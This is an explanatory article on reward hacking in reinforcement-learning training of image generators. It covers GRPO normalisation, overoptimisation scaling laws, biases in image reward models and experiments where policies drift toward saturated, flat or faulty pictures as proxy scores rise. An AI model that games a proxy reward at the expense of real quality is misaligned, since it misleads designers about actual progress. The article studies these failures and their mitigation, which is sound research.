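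The judge's biases that show up first in the policy's pictures are likely to be those that favor styles the model already draws often. If the starting model produces clip art in 30% of samples and the judge adds 0.1 to the score for it, almost every group contains examples, and the policy starts learning from them immediately. The same bonus for a style that appears in 0.1% of samples may have no effect before the run ends.

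### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The size of the bonus matters much less in the original version of GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one picture in a group of eight is ahead by 0.2 and the other seven have equal rewards. The leader is 0.175 above the group average and the standard deviation is 0.066, so its advantage is 0.175/0.066, or about 2.65. If the lead is only 0.02, both numbers are ten times smaller and the advantage is still 2.65. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference.

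Real groups also vary in quality, so the effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores. Suppose one picture in eight gets a bonus of 0.02. If quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bonus equals about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. If quality varies by only 0.01, it equals about 1.7. The same bias can therefore have more influence late in training than early on if the policy's pictures have become similar in quality.

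The division also weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards, because it enlarges only the rewards. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.04, the clip-art bonus is 0.02, and clip art starts at 10% of samples. Without the division, the log-odds of clip art rise by 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, which brings it to 15% of samples. If the spread in the group stays at 0.1, the division raises the bonus to 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so the log-odds rise by 0.2/0.04 = 5 and clip art reaches 94%. A designer who chose $\beta$ by comparing it with the raw rewards would expect 15%.

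The division also affects how fast a style spreads. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out the update for rewards that take two values, which covers a style bonus when nothing else varies. In very large groups, the division changes the growth rate from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a style at 1% grows about 5 times more slowly than one at 50%, instead of 25 times. The division helps rare styles less in small groups, since most of those groups contain no example of the style. For groups of eight, the paper's exact formula gives a factor of about 18.

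Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, argue that this division is a root cause of reward hacking in image generation. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with a version of GRPO for image generators, sampling eight pictures per prompt. One run used HPSv2 as the reward, and another used UnifiedReward, a different learned reward model. Both judges often scored the eight pictures almost identically, and the division then turned negligible gaps into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantages". In the HPSv2 run, the score kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated from around step 160. In the UnifiedReward run, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark. The pictures degraded earlier in the HPSv2 run, where scores varied less within each group.

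The remedy was to compare every picture in the group with every other and use each picture's win rate as its reward. A model trained this way showed neither defect. The new judge was also a different model, so a control run kept the UnifiedReward scores and only converted them to win rates within each group. The dark drift became much weaker. This control is the most informative evidence because both runs use the same judge and differ only in the form of the reward.

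The explanation is less certain than the result. Wang, Li and colleagues write that the gradient is proportional to one over the standard deviation, but the leads in the numerator shrink along with the standard deviation, as in the example of 0.2 and 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation always gives a group's advantages a standard deviation of 1, so a group of near-identical pictures gets as large an update as a group with real differences. Win rates don't prevent this, since a picture can win all its comparisons by a tiny margin, and *Pref-GRPO* divides win rates by their standard deviation too. If the eight pictures have a strict order, the best one has an advantage of 1.53 however small its lead. Win rates may help because they stop a single outlier from getting an advantage of 2.65, but a judge that consistently ranks the more saturated of two similar pictures first would still push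 the policy toward saturation.

Much of the evidence for reward hacking comes from looking at sample pictures, and the measured results only partly support it. On UniGenBench, a benchmark from the same team, the HPSv2 run lowered the style score from 83.9 to 75.2 and the overall score from 61.3 to 58.8, which fits the visible damage. The UnifiedReward run raised the overall score to 63.6 despite its dark pictures, so training made the pictures match their prompts better but look worse. Converting the judge's scores to win rates raised the overall score to 64.3, and replacing the judge as well raised it to 69.5, so most of the gain came from the new judge.

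Research on language models supports a narrower claim about noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a learned preference model. It attributes this to the division magnifying small random errors in the scores. Magnifying a bias affects the style more, because a bias pushes the policy the same way each time, while random errors partly cancel over many groups.

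Because the division amplifies small differences, it strengthens weak signals of every kind, including some that the designer wants. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format. Training without the division reduced the share of answers in the right format from 76% to zero, while accuracy was almost unchanged.

### What happens to true quality as the proxy rises

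In the worked example, the pictures become flatter but no worse in quality, so the change is not reward hacking in the strict sense. Now suppose the designer considers clip art worse by 0.05 and the judge's measure of quality does not capture this. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, the mean reward still rises by 0.084, while the pictures' mean value to the designer falls by 0.042.

Measuring such a fall is expensive because people have to rate fresh outputs throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of text answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy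 and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's score. The study measured the pattern in text models from the GPT-3 generation, so it is not a forecast for current image generators.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score continued upwards. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted the gold score were

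$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\log d)$$

Here $\gamma$ replaces the paper's $\beta$, to avoid confusion with the penalty, and each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The initial gain depends on $\alpha$ and the eventual loss on $\gamma$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on samples up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable at the start, where its slope is infinite.

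Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores and less loss. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The gold score eventually falls, so the proxy's errors cannot just be independent, normally distributed noise added to the true score. With such noise, only part of each proxy gain would be real (half, if the true score and the noise had equal variances), but the true score would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be present. One candidate is a bonus that the proxy gives to features of bad answers. This would also fit the gold score's initial rise, because the policy could first make large improvements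 in quality and then, once those ran out, raise its proxy score through the bonus. Their experiment does not identify the features responsible, so this remains an interpretation.

Later work found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's choices as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the starting policy, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Flatness and saturation may play the same role in images, though the study did not test this.

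Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

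A set of comparisons supports only a limited amount of optimisation, and moving the policy further risks following the proxy's errors. In theory, this limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The law fitted the measured peaks closely, but a plain logarithm fitted some of them almost as well, and a few slightly better. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted a fixed set of answers rather than training a policy. Their gold model also supplied the labels, so more labels brought the proxy closer to the truth. When people supply the labels, adding more can reduce random error but will also reproduce any taste those people share.

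The closest parallel in image generation is an experiment by Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They trained an image generator on the CLIP score alone and tracked its scores from other reward models not used in training. After 200 steps, CLIP was up by 3.4% and the others had barely moved. After 400, CLIP was up by 7.3%, while HPS was down by 2.8% and HP, the most accurate of their models at predicting human choices, was down by 4.4%. As in the text experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the stand-ins for human taste fell, but here the stand-ins didn't rise first. This may be because CLIP predicted human choices only 60% of the time in their tests.

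### When a better optimiser transfers more of the bias

Better optimisation would not cure this kind of reward hacking, because in the two-style example the policy with 94% clip art is the correct solution. A poor optimiser might stop at 45%, but its pictures would be more varied only because it had failed to find the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about diversity, arguing that under common settings the objective itself has a narrow solution, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing pressure to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as only opposing it.

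A better optimiser in this sense is one that gets closer to the maximum of the stated objective. Experiments by Gao and colleagues with two sizes of policy suggest that a larger policy is not necessarily a better optimiser. A greater distance from the starting model does not show better optimisation either. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar effect, and it reached a higher peak gold score when the two were compared at equal proxy scores. A better optimiser can also be better at finding real quality. If a painterly picture can beat every clip-art picture by more than the bonus, a stronger search is more likely to find it.

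If the judge gives neither style a bonus, a perfect optimiser would leave the two styles in their original proportions. The changes in the flat-flower and wash example came from imperfect optimisation, so better optimisation would help in that case.

A strong penalty also limits the transfer. In the first row of the table, where $\beta$ is 1, clip art only rises from 10% to 11%. But the same penalty holds back improvements in quality, which is the drawback of using it as a fix. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, add that it gives no protection if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

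Finally, the policy may rarely or never produce the style. Exponential tilting multiplies the old probability, so a style that starts at zero stays there, and one that starts at one in a million is still below 0.02% at a $\beta$ of 0.02. Stronger optimisation with a smaller penalty could in principle make the second style the majority once $\beta$ fell below about 0.007, but the trainer would first have to sample it. The drawing commands also limit what a policy that paints in code can produce. A judge that favours photographic skin texture would have little effect on a model that can only paint p5.brush strokes, whereas almost any drawing program can produce five flat petals.

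## Why would an automatic judge favour flat, simple pictures?

The worked examples above use a hypothetical judge that adds 0.1 to the score of clip art. Such a bonus could plausibly come from several sources. Researchers have measured some of them, but mostly for features other than flatness, such as how detailed a picture is or how attractive a face is.

### Detail that the prompt does not mention

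A caption is short, and a good picture contains a great deal that no caption lists, such as the grain of the paper or the light on a wall. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that this extra content lowers the score of a judge like CLIP, which compares a picture with its caption. They divide the information in a picture $v$ into the part it shares with the caption $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and the rest, $I(v|t)$. They then approximate the CLIP score as

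$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Suppose the caption holds 10 units of information and two pictures contain all of them. The one with 10 further units of detail scores 10/√(10 × 20), or 0.71, and the one with 30 further units scores 0.50. Better pictures tend to score higher while a generator is still missing parts of the prompt, but once a picture includes everything in the prompt, more detail can only lower its score.

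The formula is closer to an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP does not measure quantities of information. The formula also treats fine brushwork and random specks alike. Its prediction depends on the wording of the prompt. Bleeding pigment is unmentioned detail if the prompt is "a peach hibiscus", but part of the match if the prompt asks for a loose watercolour.

To test the argument, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic data and had a language model rewrite them in more detail. Recent generators turned the longer prompts into the 360,000 pictures of the Pick-High dataset. Each original prompt then had three pictures: one a user had rejected, one the user had chosen, and the new one. The researchers always ranked the new picture first and counted how often existing judges agreed.

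CLIP scored the new picture above the user's choice in 52.8% of cases. The contrastive score of BLIP, another image-text model, did so in 48.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so neither score clearly favours or penalises the added detail. ImageReward, a reward model built on BLIP, ranked the new picture higher in only 58.0% of cases, but HPSv2 did so in 71.6% and PickScore in 75.4%. The last two results are hard to reconcile with the paper's broad claim that reward models of this kind score detailed pictures too low.

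A second measurement gives the claim more support. Ba and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo's average scores fell when it worked from the longer prompts: CLIP from 0.340 to 0.326, ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914 and PickScore from 22.034 to 22.012. The scores use different scales, but we can compare each fall with the gain from training the same generator on the same score. The fall was about 40% of that gain for ImageReward and 3% for PickScore.

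A lower score for the richer picture may also be correct, because someone who typed "a cat" may not want the cat in a ruined abbey. Pick-High ranks the richer picture higher anyway. The reward models that Ba and colleagues trained on Pick-High matched its ranking 100% of the time. People agree with one another about pictures far less often, so the models may have learned to recognise the newer generators' output.

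As a more direct check, ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. One version of the generator was trained on a corrected matching score, which has no penalty for detail the prompt doesn't mention, and its pictures beat the original generator's 56% of the time. Another was trained on a score based only on the picture, not the prompt, and it won 71% of the time. Removing the penalty on detail therefore helped a little, and using a better measure of how pictures look helped more.

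### Questions that a clear outline answers best

Some judges answer a question such as "is this recognisably a hibiscus?" The best evidence for a yes is the features that distinguish a hibiscus from other flowers, such as its five petals and long central column. A flat picture on a plain background can show these clearly, while a loose wash may blur the petals together. The judge can therefore be right to give the flat picture a higher mark.

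Suppose a flat flower scored 10 for both recognisability and prompt adherence in Narreddi's first rubric, and a loose one scored 7 on both. The flat flower would lead by 0.054, and the aesthetics judge would have to score the loose flower 3.6 points higher to make up the difference.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits the drift towards simple scenes in some generators trained on object-detector rewards, but it is not a measurement of how these judges mark flat and loose flowers. Some evidence also suggests that recognition doesn't require simplicity. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used BLIP to match about 10,000 real paintings with descriptions of them. The average score was 0.996, and it fell to 0.086 when they shuffled the descriptions. A vision-language model had written each description while looking at the painting, which made the matching easier. Still, if a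 judge gives both the loose flower and the flat one full marks for recognisability, neither gains an advantage on that question. The bias would then matter mainly while the policy's looser flowers were still hard to identify, which may be early in training.

### Who chose, between which pictures, and how fast

A reward model can also pick up a bias from the people who supplied its data. For example, Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the annotators for HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. They consider this an advantage because such people know current fashions. To qualify, annotators had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

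Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs where confidence in the preferred picture exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless choices, but Guo and colleagues object that it also removes the disagreement that would show unconventional tastes. If 60% of annotators prefer a crisp hibiscus and 40% a loose one, the filter drops the pair. HPSv3 then has to extrapolate from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and in many of those one picture was probably just defective.

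However, the filter covers only the newly annotated pairs, which make up less than half of the training data (652,000 of about 1.5 million pairs). The rest are 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 selected from the HPSv2 data, 150,000 choices by users of the image generator Midjourney and 120,000 pairs from the ImageReward data. Different people made these choices, under different instructions.

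The pictures range in quality from 57,759 internet photographs, which Ma and colleagues selected with an aesthetic model to represent the upper limit, down to the output of early generators such as GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.1. When a professional photograph competes with a malformed picture, it can win simply because it has no visible faults. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward cleanness, and a flat flower with five petals has few places for a fault to show. This is only an inference from the make-up of the data. However, none of the listed sources draws with code, so HPSv3 had little opportunity to learn whether the soft edge of a p5.brush petal is a watercolour effect or a smudge.

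Annotators' speed may matter too, because a simple picture is quicker to take in. Ma and colleagues publish two sample records, in which annotators took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average and the fastest answered in under a second. We can't infer much about the typical choice from two records out of more than a million, and their wording suggests that annotators were asked to spot the synthetic picture rather than choose the better one.

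The annotators' written instructions, by contrast, work against flatness. They list fineness of detail first among the criteria and warn against considering only how well the picture matches the text. Annotators who followed them should have favoured the more detailed of two equally clean pictures.

Newer datasets come from larger and less controlled groups of people. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, where visitors compare pictures from more than 100 generators. Its developers removed careless voters. They also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures to make the model less sensitive to these features. This may reduce a bias towards strong colour, but it does not address a bias towards simple shapes.

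### A bias that passed from people to reward models

The most complete evidence that reward models pick up people's biases concerns faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank portraits in sets of four. Participants were told that all the portraits were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs, so generation flaws could not explain how people ranked those two. Participants tended to put the face they found more attractive first, even when told to rank by "image fidelity/quality". The tendency was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference. It was weaker among people who took longer over the survey, but not statistically significantly so. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

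The researchers then looked for the same bias in reward models. They took 100 portraits and edited 40 attributes one at a time, such as the size of the nose or the amount of make-up, to produce 16,000 pictures. For four of the five preference models, the attribute labelled "attractive" correlated more strongly with the score than any other. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger correlations. "Attractive" was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with CLIP's score, which suggests that preference training introduced the bias.

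Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less affected because its annotators were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the text, not personal taste. This fits their experiment with people, although the datasets also differ in their annotators and pictures. Besides attractiveness, the race and gender of the people in a picture also predict its score, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), in a pattern that follows real-world demographics more than any principle of quality.

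The editing method would also work well for flat petals, which these results don't cover. A program could paint the same hibiscus many times, varying only the softness of its edges or the transparency of its washes. The correlation between that feature and each judge's score would then measure the bonus directly. This would be easier than with faces, because one number in the program can control one feature of the picture.

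### How averaging can favour a picture that is nobody's favourite

A judge could also come to favour simple pictures even if no individual annotator prefers them. Krea, a company that trains image generators, reported that mixing different tastes produces bland compromises, with simple symmetric compositions and softened textures, according to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025). Krea drew this lesson from practice, not from a controlled experiment, but the standard formula for preferences shows how it could happen.

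A reward model can give its highest score to a flat, simple picture that is no annotator's favourite. Suppose half of the annotators give a loose wash 9, a flat flower 7 and a sharp ink drawing 3, and the other half swap the scores for the wash and the drawing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks the wash over the flower 88% of the time, while the second group picks the flower over the wash 98% of the time. Overall, the flower beats the wash in 55% of comparisons and, by symmetry, beats the drawing equally often. A reward model fitted to these choices therefore scores the flower highest.

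The strict filter on the HPDv3 pairs would remove such comparisons because the annotators disagree on them, while datasets that keep every vote would retain them. The resulting advantage is only 0.2 on the reward model's scale, but training can turn a preference of that size into a dominant style if the penalty is weak enough.

### Pictures that are ugly on purpose

The clearest evidence that judges favour clean pictures comes from requests for the opposite. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo and colleagues argue that training every generator towards one standard of beauty overrides what users ask for. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that people usually mark down, such as clashing colours, poor lighting or a gloomy mood. Ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten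 caption. The researchers then gave both pictures and the rewritten caption to five preference models, with CLIP and BLIP as comparisons, to see whether the picture that fitted the request would score higher. A large vision-language model, which agreed well with human raters, supplied the correct answers.

The table sets these results beside those of Ba and colleagues. The versions of CLIP and HPSv2 may differ between the two studies.

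| Judge | Scored the more detailed picture higher (Pick-High) | Scored the requested unconventional picture higher |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53% | 91% |
| PickScore | 75% | 85% |
| ImageReward | 58% | 76% |
| HPSv2 or HPSv2.1 | 72% | 57% |
| HPSv3 | not tested | 38% |

CLIP gives little credit for unrequested detail but usually recognises requested ugliness. The HPSv2 family shows the reverse pattern, and HPSv3 does worse than guessing on the second test. CLIP and BLIP could identify which picture fitted the prompt, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the preference models fail because of their training, not because the prompts are difficult. PickScore shows that preference training doesn't always have such a strong effect.

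A second experiment used 2,928 photographs with intentional blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same content from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the effect. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For photographs that imitate worn or damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points. Part of the gap may come from a preference for generated pictures over photographs, because the gap was much smaller when both pictures were AI-generated.

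Mood had a similar effect. Guo and colleagues edited a smiling face to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time, while BLIP did so 96% of the time.

DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained on such scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP, was the worst at following the unconventional prompts. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten caption fitted that caption no better than its picture for the original caption did. Krea also trained its version of FLUX on preferences, but used its own team's taste instead of a general average, and that version did better than the standard model.

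These results show a preference for polish, which is different from a preference for flatness. The conference poster by Guo and colleagues blurs the distinction by contrasting Munch's *The Scream*, which HPSv3 scores at 5.23, with "AI clip-art", which scores 10 to 15. The paper calls the same high-scoring images typical "high-aesthetic" AI pictures, and the poster's examples from DanceFlux are glossy and heavily saturated. A flat picture of a hibiscus and a glossy one are both clean, but a judge that rewards gloss would not necessarily reward the flat one.

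### One score for beauty

Guo and colleagues also make a philosophical argument based on C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple, usually numerical version of a rich value takes over people's practical reasoning. Someone who starts counting steps to become healthier may end up caring about the count. Guo and colleagues argue that a reward score similarly replaces the goal of making beautiful pictures with the goal of making pictures that score well, and replaces the user's judgment with the reward model's. Users may then adjust their own taste to what the generator returns, which Guo and colleagues call reversed alignment.

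The argument applies better to people than to generators. A generator had no richer idea of beauty to lose, and training pushes it towards higher scores. But the designer can be captured by treating a rising HPSv3 score as proof that the watercolours are improving. These experiments don't test whether users really change their taste.

There is also a good case for following common taste when the user hasn't specified a style. A person who types only "hibiscus" has given the generator no reason to depart from it, and a picture that most people like suits a greeting card or a stock illustration. HPSv3 seems to capture common taste fairly well. Ma and colleagues report that its ranking of generators correlates at 0.94 with the human ranking. Guo and colleagues accept that following general preferences can be a reasonable default and that the reward models are doing what their developers intended.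 They object to a default that persists after the user has asked for something else, and they point out that Google's Nano Banana can produce both conventional and unconventional pictures on request. A default that overrides explicit requests would also matter for Narreddi's project, because he wanted a painterly watercolour.

### Judges that favour other styles

Not all automatic judges favour clip art. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have widely used to select training pictures, scores illustration and pop art below impressionism and realism. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran it on 81,444 works of mostly modern art. The median score was 5.89 for impressionism, 5.87 for realism, 5.36 for illustration, 5.05 for pop art and 4.94 for abstract painting. With 6.5 as the threshold for high quality, 646 of 13,060 impressionist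 works passed, compared with 2 of 1,483 pop-art works. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the predictor mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. This could explain its high scores for realistic landscapes and portraits, though public records can't prove the cause.

Other developers have noticed different biases. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's team as finding that the same predictor was biased towards women, blurred backgrounds and overly soft textures. Ma and colleagues retrained an open-source aesthetic model because it strongly favoured oil paintings. When they used PickScore to choose the best candidates over several rounds of generation, the final pictures had excessively saturated colours. Some judges also push generators towards photorealism.

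HPSv3 does not obviously favour graphic design. Ma and colleagues used it to score pictures from 11 generators in 12 categories, and 10 of the generators scored lower on design than overall. The generators may be worse at design, which often includes lettering. But a strong general bonus for flat graphics should have raised these scores, unless the design pictures were not flat or had faults that cancelled it out. A policy trained on the LAION predictor might even move away from flat petals, towards something closer to an impressionist garden.

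## What styles have other image generators learned from their rewards?

If a generator takes on its judge's preferences, training it separately on different judges should produce different styles. The closest experiment to this is probably by Hong and colleagues, who trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that interprets and generates images, several times on the same prompts, changing only the reward.

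### One generator, four rewards

One run used HPSv2 as the reward, another used the object detector Grounding DINO, and a third combined the two. The fourth used ORM, a multimodal language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The runs were planned to last about 3,000 steps.

The HPSv2 run produced vivid backgrounds, dramatic lighting and colours so saturated that the pictures looked unreal. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. A conference poster by Hong and colleagues describes these as "flatter and less realistic images". Pictures from the run with the combined reward still had saturated colours.

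So the judge trained on people's taste led to glossy pictures, and the two judges that only check content led to plain ones. The content checks in Narreddi's first rubric are therefore a plausible source of his flat flowers, although his checks came from general vision-language models, not a detector. The descriptions of style also rest on looking at sample pictures, and Hong and colleagues did not measure flatness or saturation.

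They did track other scores during training. In the HPSv2 run, the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores rose while the Grounding DINO and ORM scores fell, and the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. In the Grounding DINO and ORM runs, each run's own reward rose steadily, but HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains on both of its parts. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (the probability a question-answering model assigns to the picture matching the prompt) did not rise consistently in any run.

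The saturated colours may have survived in the combined run because the detector often gives two pictures the same score. In a separate test by Hong and colleagues, the detector tied on 143 of 202 pairs and HPSv2 on none. An algorithm such as GRPO compares pictures within a group, so when two have the same detector score, their HPSv2 scores determine which becomes more likely.

### Did the pictures get worse?

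Hong and colleagues treat the falling scores as a direct sign of reward hacking, but each score comes from a judge with its own biases. If HPSv2 gives higher scores to strong colour, a plain picture of a cow could score lower even though the cow is drawn just as well.

An outside evaluation, the WISE benchmark, is more informative. Its prompts require some knowledge. For example, a picture for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. GPT-4o, a general multimodal model from OpenAI, scores each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table gives the scores for Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

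| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

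Every reward improved every score for the small model, including GPT-4o's realism score, which rose even under Grounding DINO and ORM. The small model started from such a low level that almost any sensible reward could help it.

The larger model gives better evidence of reward hacking. Training on HPSv2 alone raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly lowered its consistency. Hong and colleagues report that training on HPSv2 also lowered the larger model's scores on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, which uses two fine-tuned language models as scorers. Its score for matching the prompt fell from 0.542 to 0.521, and its score for perceived quality fell very slightly. Training on Grounding DINO also lowered the larger model's realism on WISE, by 0.03, while training on ORM raised it by about the same amount.

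The difference between the two sizes may arise because a model that is already good has less room to improve and more quality to lose. The result also fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in text models, if the smaller Janus-Pro was still on the rising part of the curve. Two sizes of one generator are too few to establish this.

### Faults that the judges do not penalise

Distorted objects and bodies appeared under all four rewards. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had extra limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with the head of a bear. To test whether existing judges penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one faulty picture for the same prompt. People decided which picture in each pair was clean. A judge got one point for scoring that picture higher and half a point for a tie.

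| Judge | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Similar accuracies in this table can have different causes. HPSv2 always scores one picture higher, but its choice is almost unrelated to the faults, and guessing would often do as well. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly give both pictures the same score. When Grounding DINO's scores differ, the clean picture scores higher in 46 of 59 cases, so the detector is insensitive to these faults but not biased towards them. The LAION aesthetic score and MANIQA, which rates image quality without using the prompt, did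 worse than guessing by more than chance would easily explain. Either would somewhat encourage a policy to produce the faulty pictures, or whatever else those pictures had in common.

One pair of pictures for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors" shows how this works. Grounding DINO gave both pictures 1.0, because both contained a bird above a pair of scissors. ORM gave both 0, as if neither matched the prompt. HPSv2 gave the clean picture 0.280 and the faulty one 0.299. If these were the only two pictures in a group, neither Grounding DINO nor ORM would provide a training signal, and HPSv2 would make the faulty picture more likely.

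The evidence supports the claim that training does not remove the faults, which is weaker than Hong and colleagues' conclusion that the policy exploits this blind spot. Scores from a new judge they built to detect faults did not rise meaningfully during training with any of the four rewards. On EvalAlign, a benchmark of how faithful a picture is to reality, the small model scored 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 afterwards. We would expect these scores to fall if the policy were gaining reward by producing malformed objects, but they stayed about the same, as they would if the reward ignored such objects.

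### Adding a judge for faults

The new judge, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. Its score is the probability of the answer "no" relative to the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{no}} + p_{\text{yes}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the picture scores 0.75.

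Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the vision-language model's instruction, without retraining the model. The procedure starts with a plain question about unrealistic artifacts and finds labelled pictures that the model misjudges. A language model reads some of these mistakes, explains what was wrong with the instruction and writes new versions. The versions that lead the vision-language model to assign the highest probability to the correct labels go on to the next round. One resulting instruction lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic style.

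ArtifactReward was right on 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, an accuracy of 0.80. Its accuracy on new pictures may be lower if the test pairs overlap with the pictures used to improve the instruction.

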